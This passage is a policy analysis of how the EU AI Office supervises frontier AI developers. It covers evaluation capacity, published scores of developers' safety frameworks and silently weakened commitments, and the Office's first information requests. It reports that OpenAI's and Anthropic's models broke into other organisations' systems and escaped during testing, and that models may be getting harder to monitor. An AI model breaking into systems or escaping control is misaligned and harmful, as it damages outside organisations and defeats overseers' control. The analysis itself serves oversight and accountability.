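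Testing in such an environment, on machines that the Commission controls, could keep experts' attacks secret from the developer. If experts instead try to break Tern's safeguards through its developer's own API, the developer can log every attack and train the classifier against it. But the developer would have to let a copy of its most valuable product run on the Commission's machines, so the Commission would need security good enough to stop professional thieves. It would also have to stop the model from getting out. In July 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Until the Commission has run an evaluation in one of these environments, they remain a plan and add nothing to what the office can do.

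### What a headcount leaves out

The office's total headcount is a poor measure of its ability to test models, as a rough calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose the safety unit has eight people who can test a model's ability to attack computer systems, and each works 44 weeks a year, for a total of 352 person-weeks. If they spend half of that time reading Model Reports and talking to developers, 176 person-weeks remain for testing. If a serious evaluation of a model like Tern takes four people six weeks, or 24 person-weeks, the unit could complete seven a year.

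Four more specialists of the same kind would raise the limit from seven evaluations to eleven. Hiring 38 lawyers would add far more to the headcount but leave the limit at seven, though they might be the right people to hire if weak legal drafting was holding up the cases. If a developer delayed access by three months, the specialists could spend a quarter of the year waiting. If the Commission never requested an evaluation, none would take place, however many people it employed.

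Readiness is therefore necessary for the AI Office to find problems that a developer has missed or hidden, but it isn't sufficient.

The AI Office might manage with a small, skilled team, but probably not with a team that lacks specialists. The maximum fine is so high that a developer might behave well even if the office is unlikely to catch it breaking the rules. Insiders can also make a small office more effective by telling it where to look, and the Commission has launched a confidential tool for whistleblowers. But the Commission can't justify a fine without staff who understand the evidence, and staff who can't tell a good test from a bad one can't use a tip about a badly designed test.

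Better indicators of readiness would measure what the staff can do. The office could publish how many evaluations it can run at once, what share of Model Reports a technical specialist reads before launch, and how long senior posts stay vacant. It could easily inflate the first two by running shallow evaluations or skimming reports, but they would still reflect its readiness better than a total headcount that combines safety engineers with people who promote the use of AI.

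Virkkunen's reply addressed a small part of this by giving the size and background of the safety unit. She also said that from August 2026 "requests for information and, where necessary, access to models will become mandatory", which concerns the power to obtain access. Müller's question about technical capacity is harder to answer with a headcount, because forty people with technical backgrounds may not include anyone who could test a model like Mythos.

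### Whether the rules fit AI agents

A fully staffed office could still fail if the rules gave it the wrong tasks. Most of this debate concerns AI agents, which are models connected to tools such as a web browser or a company's email so that they can carry out long tasks with little supervision. EU legislators negotiated the Act when most people used general-purpose models through a chat window.

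*Regulating AI Agents*, a 2026 legal analysis, argues that the Act is poorly suited to AI agents. The paper considers agents that fail while working autonomously, criminals who misuse them and unequal access to their benefits. It finds weaknesses in how the Act divides monitoring and enforcement between authorities, its reliance on industry self-regulation and the resources that governments provide. Only the last of these is a matter of capacity, since more staff at the AI Office would not change which authority is responsible for what.

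The Future Society was more hopeful in *Ahead of the Curve* (2025). It argued that the Act does cover agents, largely because companies build the most capable ones on models with systemic risk. It also argued that the model's developer, the company that builds the agent and the customer who uses it each have to control part of the risk. The Code of Practice gives this reading some support, because it treats loss of control as a systemic risk and has signatories consider a model's tool access and the degree of human oversight when identifying sources of risk.

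The two positions conflict less than they seem to, since a law can cover agents without ensuring that they are supervised well. Suppose Tern's developer sells an agent that pays invoices. Since the Omnibus, the AI Office supervises both the model and the agent, so the same people can look at the whole product. If a small Dutch company builds the agent on Tern instead, the AI Office still supervises Tern, but the Dutch authorities supervise the agent and don't automatically receive Tern's Model Report. If the agent then starts paying fraudulent invoices, the Dutch authorities may see the losses without knowing how the model behaved in tests, and the AI Office, which has the test results, may never hear of the losses.

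National readiness matters in the second case, and it is uneven. Member states had to designate their authorities and a single point of contact by 2 August 2025. In March 2026, Marcelin found only eight of the 27 contact points on the Commission's list. Some of the other 19 countries may have chosen an authority without registering a contact, but the AI Office would still have had to find out whom to contact there.

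A signatory submits its Model Report before release, but what an agent can do also depends on the tools that customers connect to it afterwards. The monitoring that the Code requires after release helps only if the developer notices customers using the model in a new and dangerous way, and the developer may not be able to see what happens inside a customer's systems.

New frontier models may be getting technically harder to monitor. The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports of this when it requested more information about their safety incidents, according to Uuk. If the reports are right, a developer could follow the Code's monitoring commitments faithfully and still learn less each year about what its agents are doing. More staff would help the AI Office notice this, but fixing it would require better monitoring techniques or limits on what developers let such models do.

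## Scores of developers' safety frameworks and how the frameworks change

Outside researchers were already grading AI developers while the AI Office was hiring staff to supervise them. Many developers publish their safety frameworks, so researchers can score the text and compare versions without waiting for the Office. These studies measure what developers promise, which is easier to change than a test or a classifier. A developer may keep, exceed or break its promises.

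### Twelve frameworks against the standards of older industries

The most detailed scores come from SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve companies that had published a framework, as they had promised to do at the 2024 Seoul summit. Six others, including the French developer Mistral, had made the same promise but had not published one.

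The team took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power and sorted them into four groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. To meet one criterion, a company has to state the most risk it will accept in each area, for example as a number of deaths from biological weapons. To meet another, it needs an executive in charge of risk.

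Each framework gets 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. A company that doesn't mention the subject gets 0%, one that covers part of it with few details gets 25%, and one that gives substantial detail with minor gaps gets 75%. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". The team weights the criteria by importance to get a score for each group, then averages the four groups. Anthropic's overall score is therefore

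(26 + 21 + 41 + 49) / 4 ≈ 34%.

That was the highest of the twelve scores. OpenAI came second with 33%, the Emirati company G42 third with 24%, and the Canadian developer Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. The team also built a composite of the best current practice by taking the highest score any company achieved on each criterion, and it scored 54%, three times the median.

The gap between the composite and the median is widest in governance (75% against 20%) and narrowest in risk analysis (39% against 17%). Stelling and colleagues suggest that this is because AI developers could copy the risk committees and internal auditors that banks and nuclear operators have long had, while good methods for analysing frontier risk may not exist yet. No company scored above 10% on looking for kinds of risk it didn't already know about. The median score was 6% for measures against loss of control,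 a risk that every signatory of the Code must consider.

These percentages don't measure absolute safety, so a framework that scores 34% isn't twice as safe as one that scores 17%. The scores are low partly because SaferAI deliberately set its standard above current industry practice.

The main limit of the scores is that they measure what companies write, not what they do. A careless company with a detailed framework will outscore a careful one that publishes little. xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results but released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. Companies also get credit for having a process, whether or not it is any good. A developer could set its danger thresholds so high that no model would ever cross them and still get credit for having thresholds. Without running any more tests, a company could approach the composite's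 54% by copying its competitors' best clauses.

Some of the scoring depends on judgement. One researcher scored three of the groups, another scored governance, and two more checked the results for consistency. SaferAI also discloses that it helped G42 write the framework that came third. It published its reasons and supporting quotations for all 780 scores, so readers can check them.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

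The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on more than their frameworks. Its summer edition, published in July, covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six domains, from tests for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June from public documents and a survey, which five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts, most of them professors, then gave letter grades in the domains they knew best. They chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades, counting an A as 4 points and an F as 0.

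| Developer | Overall grade, 2026 | Grade for safety framework, 2026 | SaferAI's framework score, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | 34% |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | 20% |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | 21% |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | Not scored |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | Not scored |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | 16% |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | Not scored |
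| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | Not scored |

The index gives OpenAI an overall grade of C+ in its text but C in its table. The C is probably right, because OpenAI's score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 required for a C+.

The two sets of framework scores put the companies in nearly the same order. This agreement is weaker confirmation than two fully independent assessments would give, because the Future of Life Institute did its own grading but used SaferAI's categories for this domain and drew on evidence that SaferAI supplied. The order can change a good deal when a scorecard covers more than frameworks. Stelling and colleagues scored Meta one point above Google DeepMind, but they note that Google DeepMind scored 20% and Meta 5% on another scorecard, AI Lab Watch.

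The index uses the EU's Code of Practice in two ways. Signing the Code is one of ten indicators of how openly a company shares information, so a company can earn credit for signing before changing anything. The institute also showed reviewers the relevant parts of the Code next to the evidence on each company. For example, signatories to the Code set clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable risk, and reviewers could compare this with how each company defines harm. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI's threshold for catastrophic misuse is more than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage. Google DeepMind distinguishes severe harm from significant harm but doesn't describe either in detail.

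The institute told its reviewers to treat the Code as background, not as a marking scheme, so the grades don't measure compliance, and a C doesn't mean that a company has broken the Code. The reviewers could grade only what was public, and Mistral and DeepSeek, which each got an F for their frameworks, haven't published any. A regulator may still have a framework to read in such cases, because signatories submit theirs to the AI Office.

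The overall grades also reflect the institute's own aims. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. The AI Act contains no such ban, so the framework grade is more relevant to the Act than the overall grade.

Meta has risen from D to D+ since the winter 2025 edition, while OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek have fallen. But the institute has also added a new reviewer and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use. A company's grade could therefore change even if the company changed nothing, which also complicates comparisons between signatories and other developers.

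### The retreat from promises to pause

Several developers once promised to stop developing or releasing a model if they couldn't make it safe enough. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned such pledges. OpenAI can now relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. One reviewer judged that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in its earlier frameworks, and that Meta had also retreated. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and panel member, says on the institute's summary page that companies are now planning releases "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

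Anthropic's change attracted the most criticism. The company had described its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, removed the promise to pause unilaterally. Anthropic now promises only to consider a pause, under conditions that depend on its competitors. The new version also separates what Anthropic will do by itself from more ambitious measures it recommends for the whole industry.

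Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weaker safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace of development and the world could become less safe. Stelling and colleagues mention another argument for flexibility, that rigid commitments can distort a company's assessment of risk. Employees have a reason not to conclude that a model is dangerous if that conclusion automatically stops work.

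The first argument has some merit, since a pause by one company might reduce the total risk very little and would cost that company a great deal. But a company that only wanted to drop an expensive promise would make the same argument, and if every developer accepts it, nobody pauses. Reviewers feared this kind of race to the bottom. When each company's safeguards depend on its competitors', one company that relaxes its safeguards allows the others to do the same.

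The old promise was also weaker than its reputation. Stelling and colleagues point out that version 2.2 already let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if a competitor lacked equivalent ones, as long as Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to regulate. Version 3.0 also added a requirement that Anthropic publish a report on the risks of its systems every three to six months, whether or not it is releasing a model, and some of these reports go to outside reviewers. The Future of Life Institute's panel still gave Anthropic the best grade for its framework, though the institute recommends restoring the pause commitment.

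A law that binds all the large developers could solve the problem Anthropic describes. The Code requires signatories to keep systemic risks acceptable whatever their competitors are doing. The loss of the voluntary pledges may matter little if the AI Office enforces that requirement, but otherwise European users will have lost a safeguard that the Act was supposed to reinforce.

Anthropic announced the change and explained it at length, but neither xAI nor Google DeepMind clearly justified the weakenings that Stelling and colleagues found in their frameworks in 2025. xAI, for example, had committed to having outside testers attack its safeguards, but the next version of its framework said only that it might give outsiders unredacted copies of its publications. A reader has to compare the two versions line by line to find such a change.

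### How Zhu counts what developers leave out

Zhu made that comparison systematically, collecting 43 versions of the twelve developers' frameworks and whatever each developer had published about its revisions. He also collected nine related documents to check whether a promise missing from a new framework had moved elsewhere. Seven developers had at least two labelled versions, for a total of 19 revisions.

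Anthropic published a redline, a copy of the framework with every edit marked, for five of these revisions. Six revisions came with an itemised list of changes and four with an announcement in prose. xAI published no explanation for any of its four. Zhu followed 710 commitments through twelve of the revisions that had no redline, including all of xAI's. A commitment is any statement that the developer will, or may, do something.

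He first classified each commitment as unchanged, stronger, weaker, removed, moved to another document or new. If a commitment was stronger in one respect and weaker in another, he counted it as weaker. A change is material if it affects what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how firm the obligation is, what the developer discloses or what happens as a result. Rewording that leaves the commitment equally strong is not a material change.

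Next, he asked whether someone who read only the developer's explanation would learn of the change. Suppose Tern's developer had promised that outside experts "will" test its classifier before each launch, and the new framework says they "may". If the developer writes that it has loosened its commitments on outside testing, the change is announced. If it writes that it has updated the section on outside testing, the change is partly announced, because readers know which section changed but not how. If it mentions only "various clarifications", the change is silent.

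The silent revision rate has a strict form, which counts partly announced changes as silent, and a lenient form, which doesn't:

strict rate = (silent + partly announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

Suppose a revision contains 20 material changes, of which the developer announces 8, partly announces 7 and does not announce 5. The strict rate, which counts partly announced changes as unannounced, is (5 + 7) / 20 = 60%. The lenient rate is 5 / 20 = 25%. The difference of 35 percentage points is the share of partly announced changes.

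### Two-thirds of changes are hard to find

Eight of the traced revisions came with an explanation, and together they contained 392 material changes. Zhu classed 252 of these changes as silent under the strict measure (64%, 95% confidence interval 59 to 69%) and 118 under the lenient measure (30%). For the third of changes that were silent only under the strict measure, developers had named the general subject of the change but not what they had done.

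| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
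| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |

Anthropic's version 3.0 shows that a developer can be open about a large change and still leave out many smaller ones. Anthropic discussed the pause pledge at length but did not disclose 27 of the revision's 86 material changes, even by the lenient measure. One of these dropped a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic also published no redline for this revision.

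Other developers announced new versions of their frameworks without mentioning changes that bear directly on safety. OpenAI had promised to continue giving outside researchers and governments access to its models. The next version kept only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and none of the twelve items in OpenAI's list of changes mentioned the change. Google DeepMind has a threshold for models that speed up AI research, and it had given a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example. It replaced this with an unspecified acceleration over "historical rates", but its announcement described its thresholds as "sharpened".

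Itemised lists had a slightly lower strict omission rate than prose announcements (61% against 70%), but eight revisions are too few to rule out chance. The number of items a developer listed seemed to matter more than the length of its explanation. Redlines show every change, so their omission rate is zero by definition. Zhu examined one of Anthropic's smaller revisions, which had both a redline and written summaries. The redline marked all five material changes, but on the strict measure, readers of the summaries alone would have missed two.

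Across all twelve revisions, including xAI's, 230 of the 306 changes to existing commitments (75%) weakened, removed or relocated them. The share is still 70% without the mixed cases that Zhu counted as weaker. But developers also added 173 commitments, and when those are included, weakenings make up just under half of all material changes. Meta's revision weakened 11 commitments and added 57, so frameworks aren't simply shrinking.

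On the strict measure, developers were also silent about more of their weakenings (70%) than their strengthenings (52%). Zhu reports that a gap this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time, but his test treats every change as independent, even though the same people at a company wrote many of them at once. Counting revisions rather than individual changes is safer. Weakenings were more often silent than strengthenings in seven of the eight revisions. If the opposite result were equally likely in each revision, at least seven would show this pattern about 3.5% of the time, which is still fairly good evidence of a real difference.

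That imbalance suggests decoupling more than structural secrecy. However, Zhu doesn't infer an intent to conceal. The staff who write these explanations may also have designed the new measures, and naturally want to talk about them.

### How far to trust the coding

No other person independently checked Zhu's coding. Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, helped with the first pass, and Zhu then reviewed the disputed cases himself, knowing what he expected to find. The later checks also relied on Claude models, so an Anthropic product helped grade the documents of Anthropic and its competitors. The coding doesn't seem to have been lenient toward Anthropic, whose strict rates of 56% and 67% are close to the average, but coding by a team of people would be more convincing.

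In one check, two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 commitments. Zhu measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. The models' agreement with his coding was 0.92 or higher on whether a change was material and which way it went, but only about 0.6 on whether the developer had announced it. Researchers usually require at least 0.667 even for tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreements were over whether a change was announced or partly announced. The two models' strict rates for the sample were 52% and 55%, compared with Zhu's 58%, so another coder might lower the headline figure by a few points without changing the general picture.

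The results also depend on how finely one divides the text. If a developer loosens three related promises and mentions them only as a group, counting each one separately raises the number of unannounced changes. When Zhu counted whole sections instead of single commitments, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. Nobody has calculated the same rate for safety documents in aviation or medicine, so it is hard to say whether 64% is unusually high.

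The rate also weights every material change equally, whether it drops a promise to pause or replaces the names of three committees with a vague reference to "appropriate" governance. A developer could announce twenty minor changes, hide one dangerous one and still have an excellent rate. The AI Office should therefore use the rate to decide which revisions to read closely, not to judge how bad they are.

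### When a weaker text matters

A developer can weaken its framework while improving its practice. Suppose Tern's developer used to promise four weeks of outside testing before each launch but allowed only two days. It now allows a month, but its lawyers have changed "will" to "may" in the framework in case a future test runs late. SaferAI would lower the framework's score, and Zhu would record a weakened commitment, even though the next model will be better tested than the last.

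Regulation can give developers a reason to make fewer or vaguer promises, because they may be fined for breaking them. Stelling and colleagues note that under California's law, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. Falling scores after August 2026 could therefore mean that developers were taking enforcement seriously. Scores might also rise only because developers had hired people who knew what graders were looking for.

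Even so, without the promise, Tern's developer could later fall behind a competitor and cut testing back to two days without breaking any commitment, and the AI Office would find it harder to object. Stelling and colleagues conclude that current frameworks are more useful to companies still learning how to manage risk than to outsiders who want to hold those companies to account. Flexible wording helps companies learn, but it also makes them harder to hold to account.

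The timing of a change helps to show whether a weakened framework is a cause for concern. A developer that removes a threshold years before any model could reach it may have found a better measure. Removing a threshold that a model has already passed looks much worse. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the company dropped from the version it published in August 2025. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4, released that July, had already exceeded the draft's cyber capability thresholds.

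None of these studies can yet show whether the Act's enforcement works, so they are more useful as a baseline. SaferAI scored frameworks from 2025 or earlier, the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence in June 2026, and at least ten of the twelve revisions that Zhu traced came before the AI Office could enforce anything. Zhu also compared revisions from before and after January 2026, when California's law began to require a justification for material changes. The strict rate was 60% before and 67% after. One group had only three revisions and the other five, so the increase doesn't show that the law made things worse, but there is no sign that requiring a justification made changes easier to find.

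The Code has a similar gap. It requires signatories to attach a changelog explaining how and why they changed their framework, but a developer could satisfy this with the kind of general summary that left a third of changes only partly announced. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and state whether it strengthens or weakens the framework. This would make any weakening visible but wouldn't prevent it, and a developer could comply by publishing a redline without changing how it tests its models.

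The first sign of an effect would be new content that the Code requires and other rules don't. Harmful manipulation is a good marker because the Code requires signatories to always consider it, while California defines catastrophic risk by deaths, injuries and property damage. In SaferAI's assessment, only Google DeepMind covered all four risks the Code names, including manipulation. Anthropic has since set thresholds for manipulation in a separate compliance document but not in its main policy. This suggests that a company can respond to regulation by adding a document without changing the policy it treats as its own.

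It would be better evidence if several signatories changed their frameworks after the AI Office had raised the same weakness with each of them, especially if developers outside the Code did not. One good revision wouldn't be enough, because Google DeepMind had already reduced its strict rate to 48% before enforcement began. Developers would also have to keep their new promises. For example, if Tern's developer restored its promise of four weeks' testing, the logs for its next model should show four weeks of tests.

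The AI Office is better placed than anyone else to check this. It receives every update to a signatory's framework, so, as Zhu points out, it could already calculate each signatory's silent revision rate. It can also request the test logs and compare them with what the signatory promised, which no outside researcher can do.

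## What the AI Office has done with its powers

The AI Office first used its formal powers on 24 August 2026, when it sent developers requests for information. In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. By 3 December there was no public report of it taking any stronger step against a developer of a general-purpose model, such as an evaluation, binding commitment, corrective measure or fine.

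### The first requests for information

Sources disagree about the date of the AI Office's first requests for information. Mondaq, which carries law firms' articles, gives 29 August. That is too late, because the Commission's vice-president Henna Virkkunen had already announced the requests in an interview published on 26 August in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, gives an earlier date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission doesn't seem to have published a date itself. The confusion may come from a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen wrote on the weekend of 29 August, quoted in Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026).

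The Commission sent one set of requests, on safety and security, to some developers of the most advanced models. It asked how they stop people or an AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen didn't name the recipients, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked whether they were among them.

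The other set of requests concerned copyright and went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) gives "more than 30" as the total for both subjects, so the number of developers that had to answer questions about safety is not public.

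Only the safety requests have much to do with frontier risk. A developer could publish an excellent summary of its training data and still sell a model that helps people build weapons. Most of the "more than 30 requests" were copyright enforcement, so the total is not a good measure of safety oversight.

The choice of recipients also makes the safety requests hard to interpret. Virkkunen said the Commission did not send requests to every developer because it had been in close dialogue with some of them. A developer that received no request may have already answered the same questions, or may just have been on good terms with the AI Office. In May, Christoph had discussed having the office ask every signatory how it was meeting its commitments. That would have given the office a baseline and let it compare developers' answers to identical questions.

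Each request was titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler. When the AI Office supervises AI systems, a company may ignore a simple request and risks a fine only if it gives a misleading answer. Model developers have to answer, but Euractiv reports that the Commission would send a second request before fining a developer for not answering.

The developers replied, but eleven weeks after the first requests the AI Office was still analysing their answers. A regulator could send the same questions without planning to act on the answers, since a questionnaire takes little effort. The requests would be better evidence that oversight reduces risk if the office used the replies, for example by asking a developer that gave outside testers two days to give them a month.

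### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

In mid-October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* adds that Virkkunen convened the scientific panel on 9 October and confirmed the investigation at a summit in Dublin. But the only measures that article describes are requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring, the same subjects as in August.

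Virkkunen was more cautious in November, when she told journalists in Lisbon that the first step is always a request for information and that the Commission could also open investigations, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The October "investigation" was therefore probably an exchange of questions and answers, not a formal proceeding that could end in a fine.

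She also disclosed that the AI Office had sent the two companies more specific questions on Friday 6 November. It asked how many incidents had occurred, which models caused them and which ones affected Europe. Uuk reports that it also asked how the developers had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. Both companies had reported incidents, but Virkkunen said that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

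These questions are more useful than the August ones because they cover what the developers have changed. A developer that had changed nothing would have to admit it or risk a fine for a misleading answer. But the questions came late. The best-known incidents took place in July or earlier, and the AI Office had held its powers for 96 days before it asked about them in this detail.

The delay may have a legal cause. Some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models on the market, and these models were still in testing when they escaped. A Commission official told reporters that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but they do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico expects this broad reading to lead to the first legal disputes. If the EU's Court of Justice rejected this reading, the AI Office could still supervise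 these developers' released models but might be unable to penalise the escapes.

### Why an evaluation could be under way unnoticed

The Commission sent its most recent requests on 2 December, the day an EU ban on AI "nudification" apps took effect. It asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they keep such apps off their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The ban is part of the AI Act, but the Commission sent these requests under the Digital Services Act, so they don't count as supervision of frontier models.

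An evaluation could have taken place without being reported, because much of the procedure is not public. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, sets out that procedure. The Commission first adopts a decision that specifies what access it needs and by when. It can demand as much access as the developer's own employees have, including to the model's weights (the numbers set during training that make the model work) and to the machines that host it.

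The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging of the experts' tests. The developer of Tern, the hypothetical model, could then not train its classifier against their attacks, even if they tested through its API.

Outside experts must be independent of the developer. The Commission checks for shared ownership, staff or resources and for contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. These checks could exclude many of the best-qualified people, since developers hire the same specialists to test their models. The Commission can appoint members of the scientific panel directly, but it has to recruit anyone else through an open call or procurement procedure. Even a determined office might not have been able to arrange all this and finish an evaluation by December.

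If a published result showed that experts got past Tern's safeguards in 30 of 100 attempts, it would be evidence that the safeguards were weak, but also that the AI Office could find such problems. A low success rate would be reassuring only if the experts had enough time and access. The number of corrective measures is also hard to interpret, because it rises both when models get worse and when the regulator gets better at finding faults.

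A binding commitment is useful only if its wording is specific enough for the AI Office to check. The Office can check "four weeks of outside testing before every launch" but not "a stronger culture of safety". A fine would prove only that a developer broke a rule. That rule might be the duty to answer a letter, and the developer might pay without changing its safeguards.

### The life of a Model Report

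The AI Office should have received a Model Report long before any of these measures. Signatories to the Code of Practice must send the report by the time they release the model, but the Code sets no minimum number of days between the report and the release. If the office considers a signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory may send an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later. The interim report must explain why the signatory decided to proceed and how the model changes the overall risk, but it doesn't have to include the full test results.

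Suppose Tern's developer plans a launch on 1 March 2027. It has to confirm its safety framework by 15 February. On launch day it sends an interim Model Report, and the full report is due on 22 March. Customers could have been using Tern for three weeks before anyone at the AI Office learned that testers had spent only two days on its classifier.

In the full report, the signatory has to describe the risks, tests and safeguards, and state what would invalidate its conclusion that the remaining risk is acceptable. That statement is useful because the AI Office can check whether any of those conditions has occurred. For example, if the developer's case for Tern assumes that nobody will connect it to software for attacking networks, a customer who does so undermines that case.

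The signatory then has to repeat its assessment and update the report. It must also do so when it expects a substantial change in how people use the model. For a signatory's most capable models, the Code requires an update at least every six months, with exceptions, such as when a successor is imminent. Tern's update would be due by 1 September.

The public sees much less than the AI Office does. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories publish high-level summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports when this is needed to reduce risk. They don't have to do so for a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" compared with another model. Several developers publish long system cards (documents about a model's tests and safeguards), as they did before the Code existed. Outsiders can't see whether the version for the AI Office contains worse findings.

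### What it would mean to reject a report

Nothing in the Act allows the AI Office to reject a Model Report. If someone claims that it has, they could mean any of several things:

- An official told the developer in a dialogue that the report was inadequate, which has no legal force.
- The Commission formally requested the missing evidence.
- The AI Office concluded that the developer was not following the Code, so the developer has to show compliance with the Act in some other way.
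- The Commission ordered an interim measure to keep the model off the market.

An interim measure would come closest to refusing approval. The implementing regulation lets the Commission order one before it opens proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the developer appears, on a first look, to have infringed the Act. A badly written report would not meet these conditions. A developer might challenge the power in court, because the Act's articles on models don't mention interim measures, whereas the Digital Services Act provides for them in its main text.

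A "revised" report is just as ambiguous. The developer may only have sent its routine six-month update, corrected a table or rewritten a vague chapter. The revision is good evidence of lower risk only if the developer ran new tests and changed the model.

Outsiders could look for signs that the AI Office has acted. A model might go on sale in the US in March but not in the EU until May. A second edition of its system card might include a month of testing that the first lacked. Researchers who send the model the same dangerous requests every week might find that it suddenly refuses more of them. If the developer contested a formal decision by the Office, the case would appear in the EU court's public register.

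Each trace has other possible explanations, since developers have also delayed European launches over privacy law and improve their classifiers without being asked. Several traces together are more convincing, especially if the new safeguard addresses a weakness that the AI Office is known to have asked about. Anyone in the EU can also request the AI Office's correspondence with developers under the EU's law on access to documents. The Commission can refuse in order to protect an investigation or commercial secrets, but a refusal may still confirm that the correspondence exists.

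### Compliance or passivity

A short list of orders could mean that developers comply when the AI Office talks to them, or that the office doesn't act when they fail to comply. For example, two offices might each issue no orders in their first year. One raised 20 problems with developers, saw 18 fixed within three months and is now testing the models affected by the other two. The other raised four problems, accepted a promise in each case and closed its files. The numbers of problems raised, fixed and still open would distinguish the two offices, and the AI Office could publish those numbers without revealing company secrets.

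The AI Office has not done so. Uuk reports that on 16 November it described its enforcement activities to the Advisory Forum, a body that represents commercial and other interests. A few outsiders therefore know more than the public does. The Office also has channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models. In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the European Commission promises to treat these submissions confidentially, but a yearly total would not identify anyone.

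The AI Office has issued no orders, even though the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models gave it at least two obvious candidates for an evaluation. A lack of incidents therefore doesn't explain the lack of orders. The break-ins don't prove a breach of the Act, since a developer can take reasonable precautions and still have an accident. The office must carry out an evaluation before it can request mitigation of a systemic risk, so the lack of such a request isn't separate evidence of good conduct.

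California went from inquiry to lawsuit over the same events in about the time the AI Office took to send its second set of questions. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack in September and demanded documents from OpenAI. He sued the company in mid-November, according to TRT Haber's *California, Hugging Face saldırısı nedeniyle OpenAI'a dava açtı*. He accuses it of knowingly testing a dangerous product without proper safeguards and misleading the public. OpenAI objects that he has singled it out for a problem that every large developer has found. The accusations are unproven, and Bonta relied on state laws on unfair competition and public harm rather than a new law with untested limits.

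Three weeks is a quick start for a new regulator. The AI Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser, a post that was vacant for much of 2025. He will support its work on testing models.

Whether the Commission demands access to models will be an informative test of its oversight. In May, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* described the Commission as dependent on developers' goodwill. OpenAI had offered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, but four or five meetings with Anthropic had not yet produced access to Mythos. Anthropic's later offer to ENISA was also voluntary. Since August the Commission has been able to demand access. If a year from now it still relies only on offers, passivity will be a better explanation than a lack of legal power.

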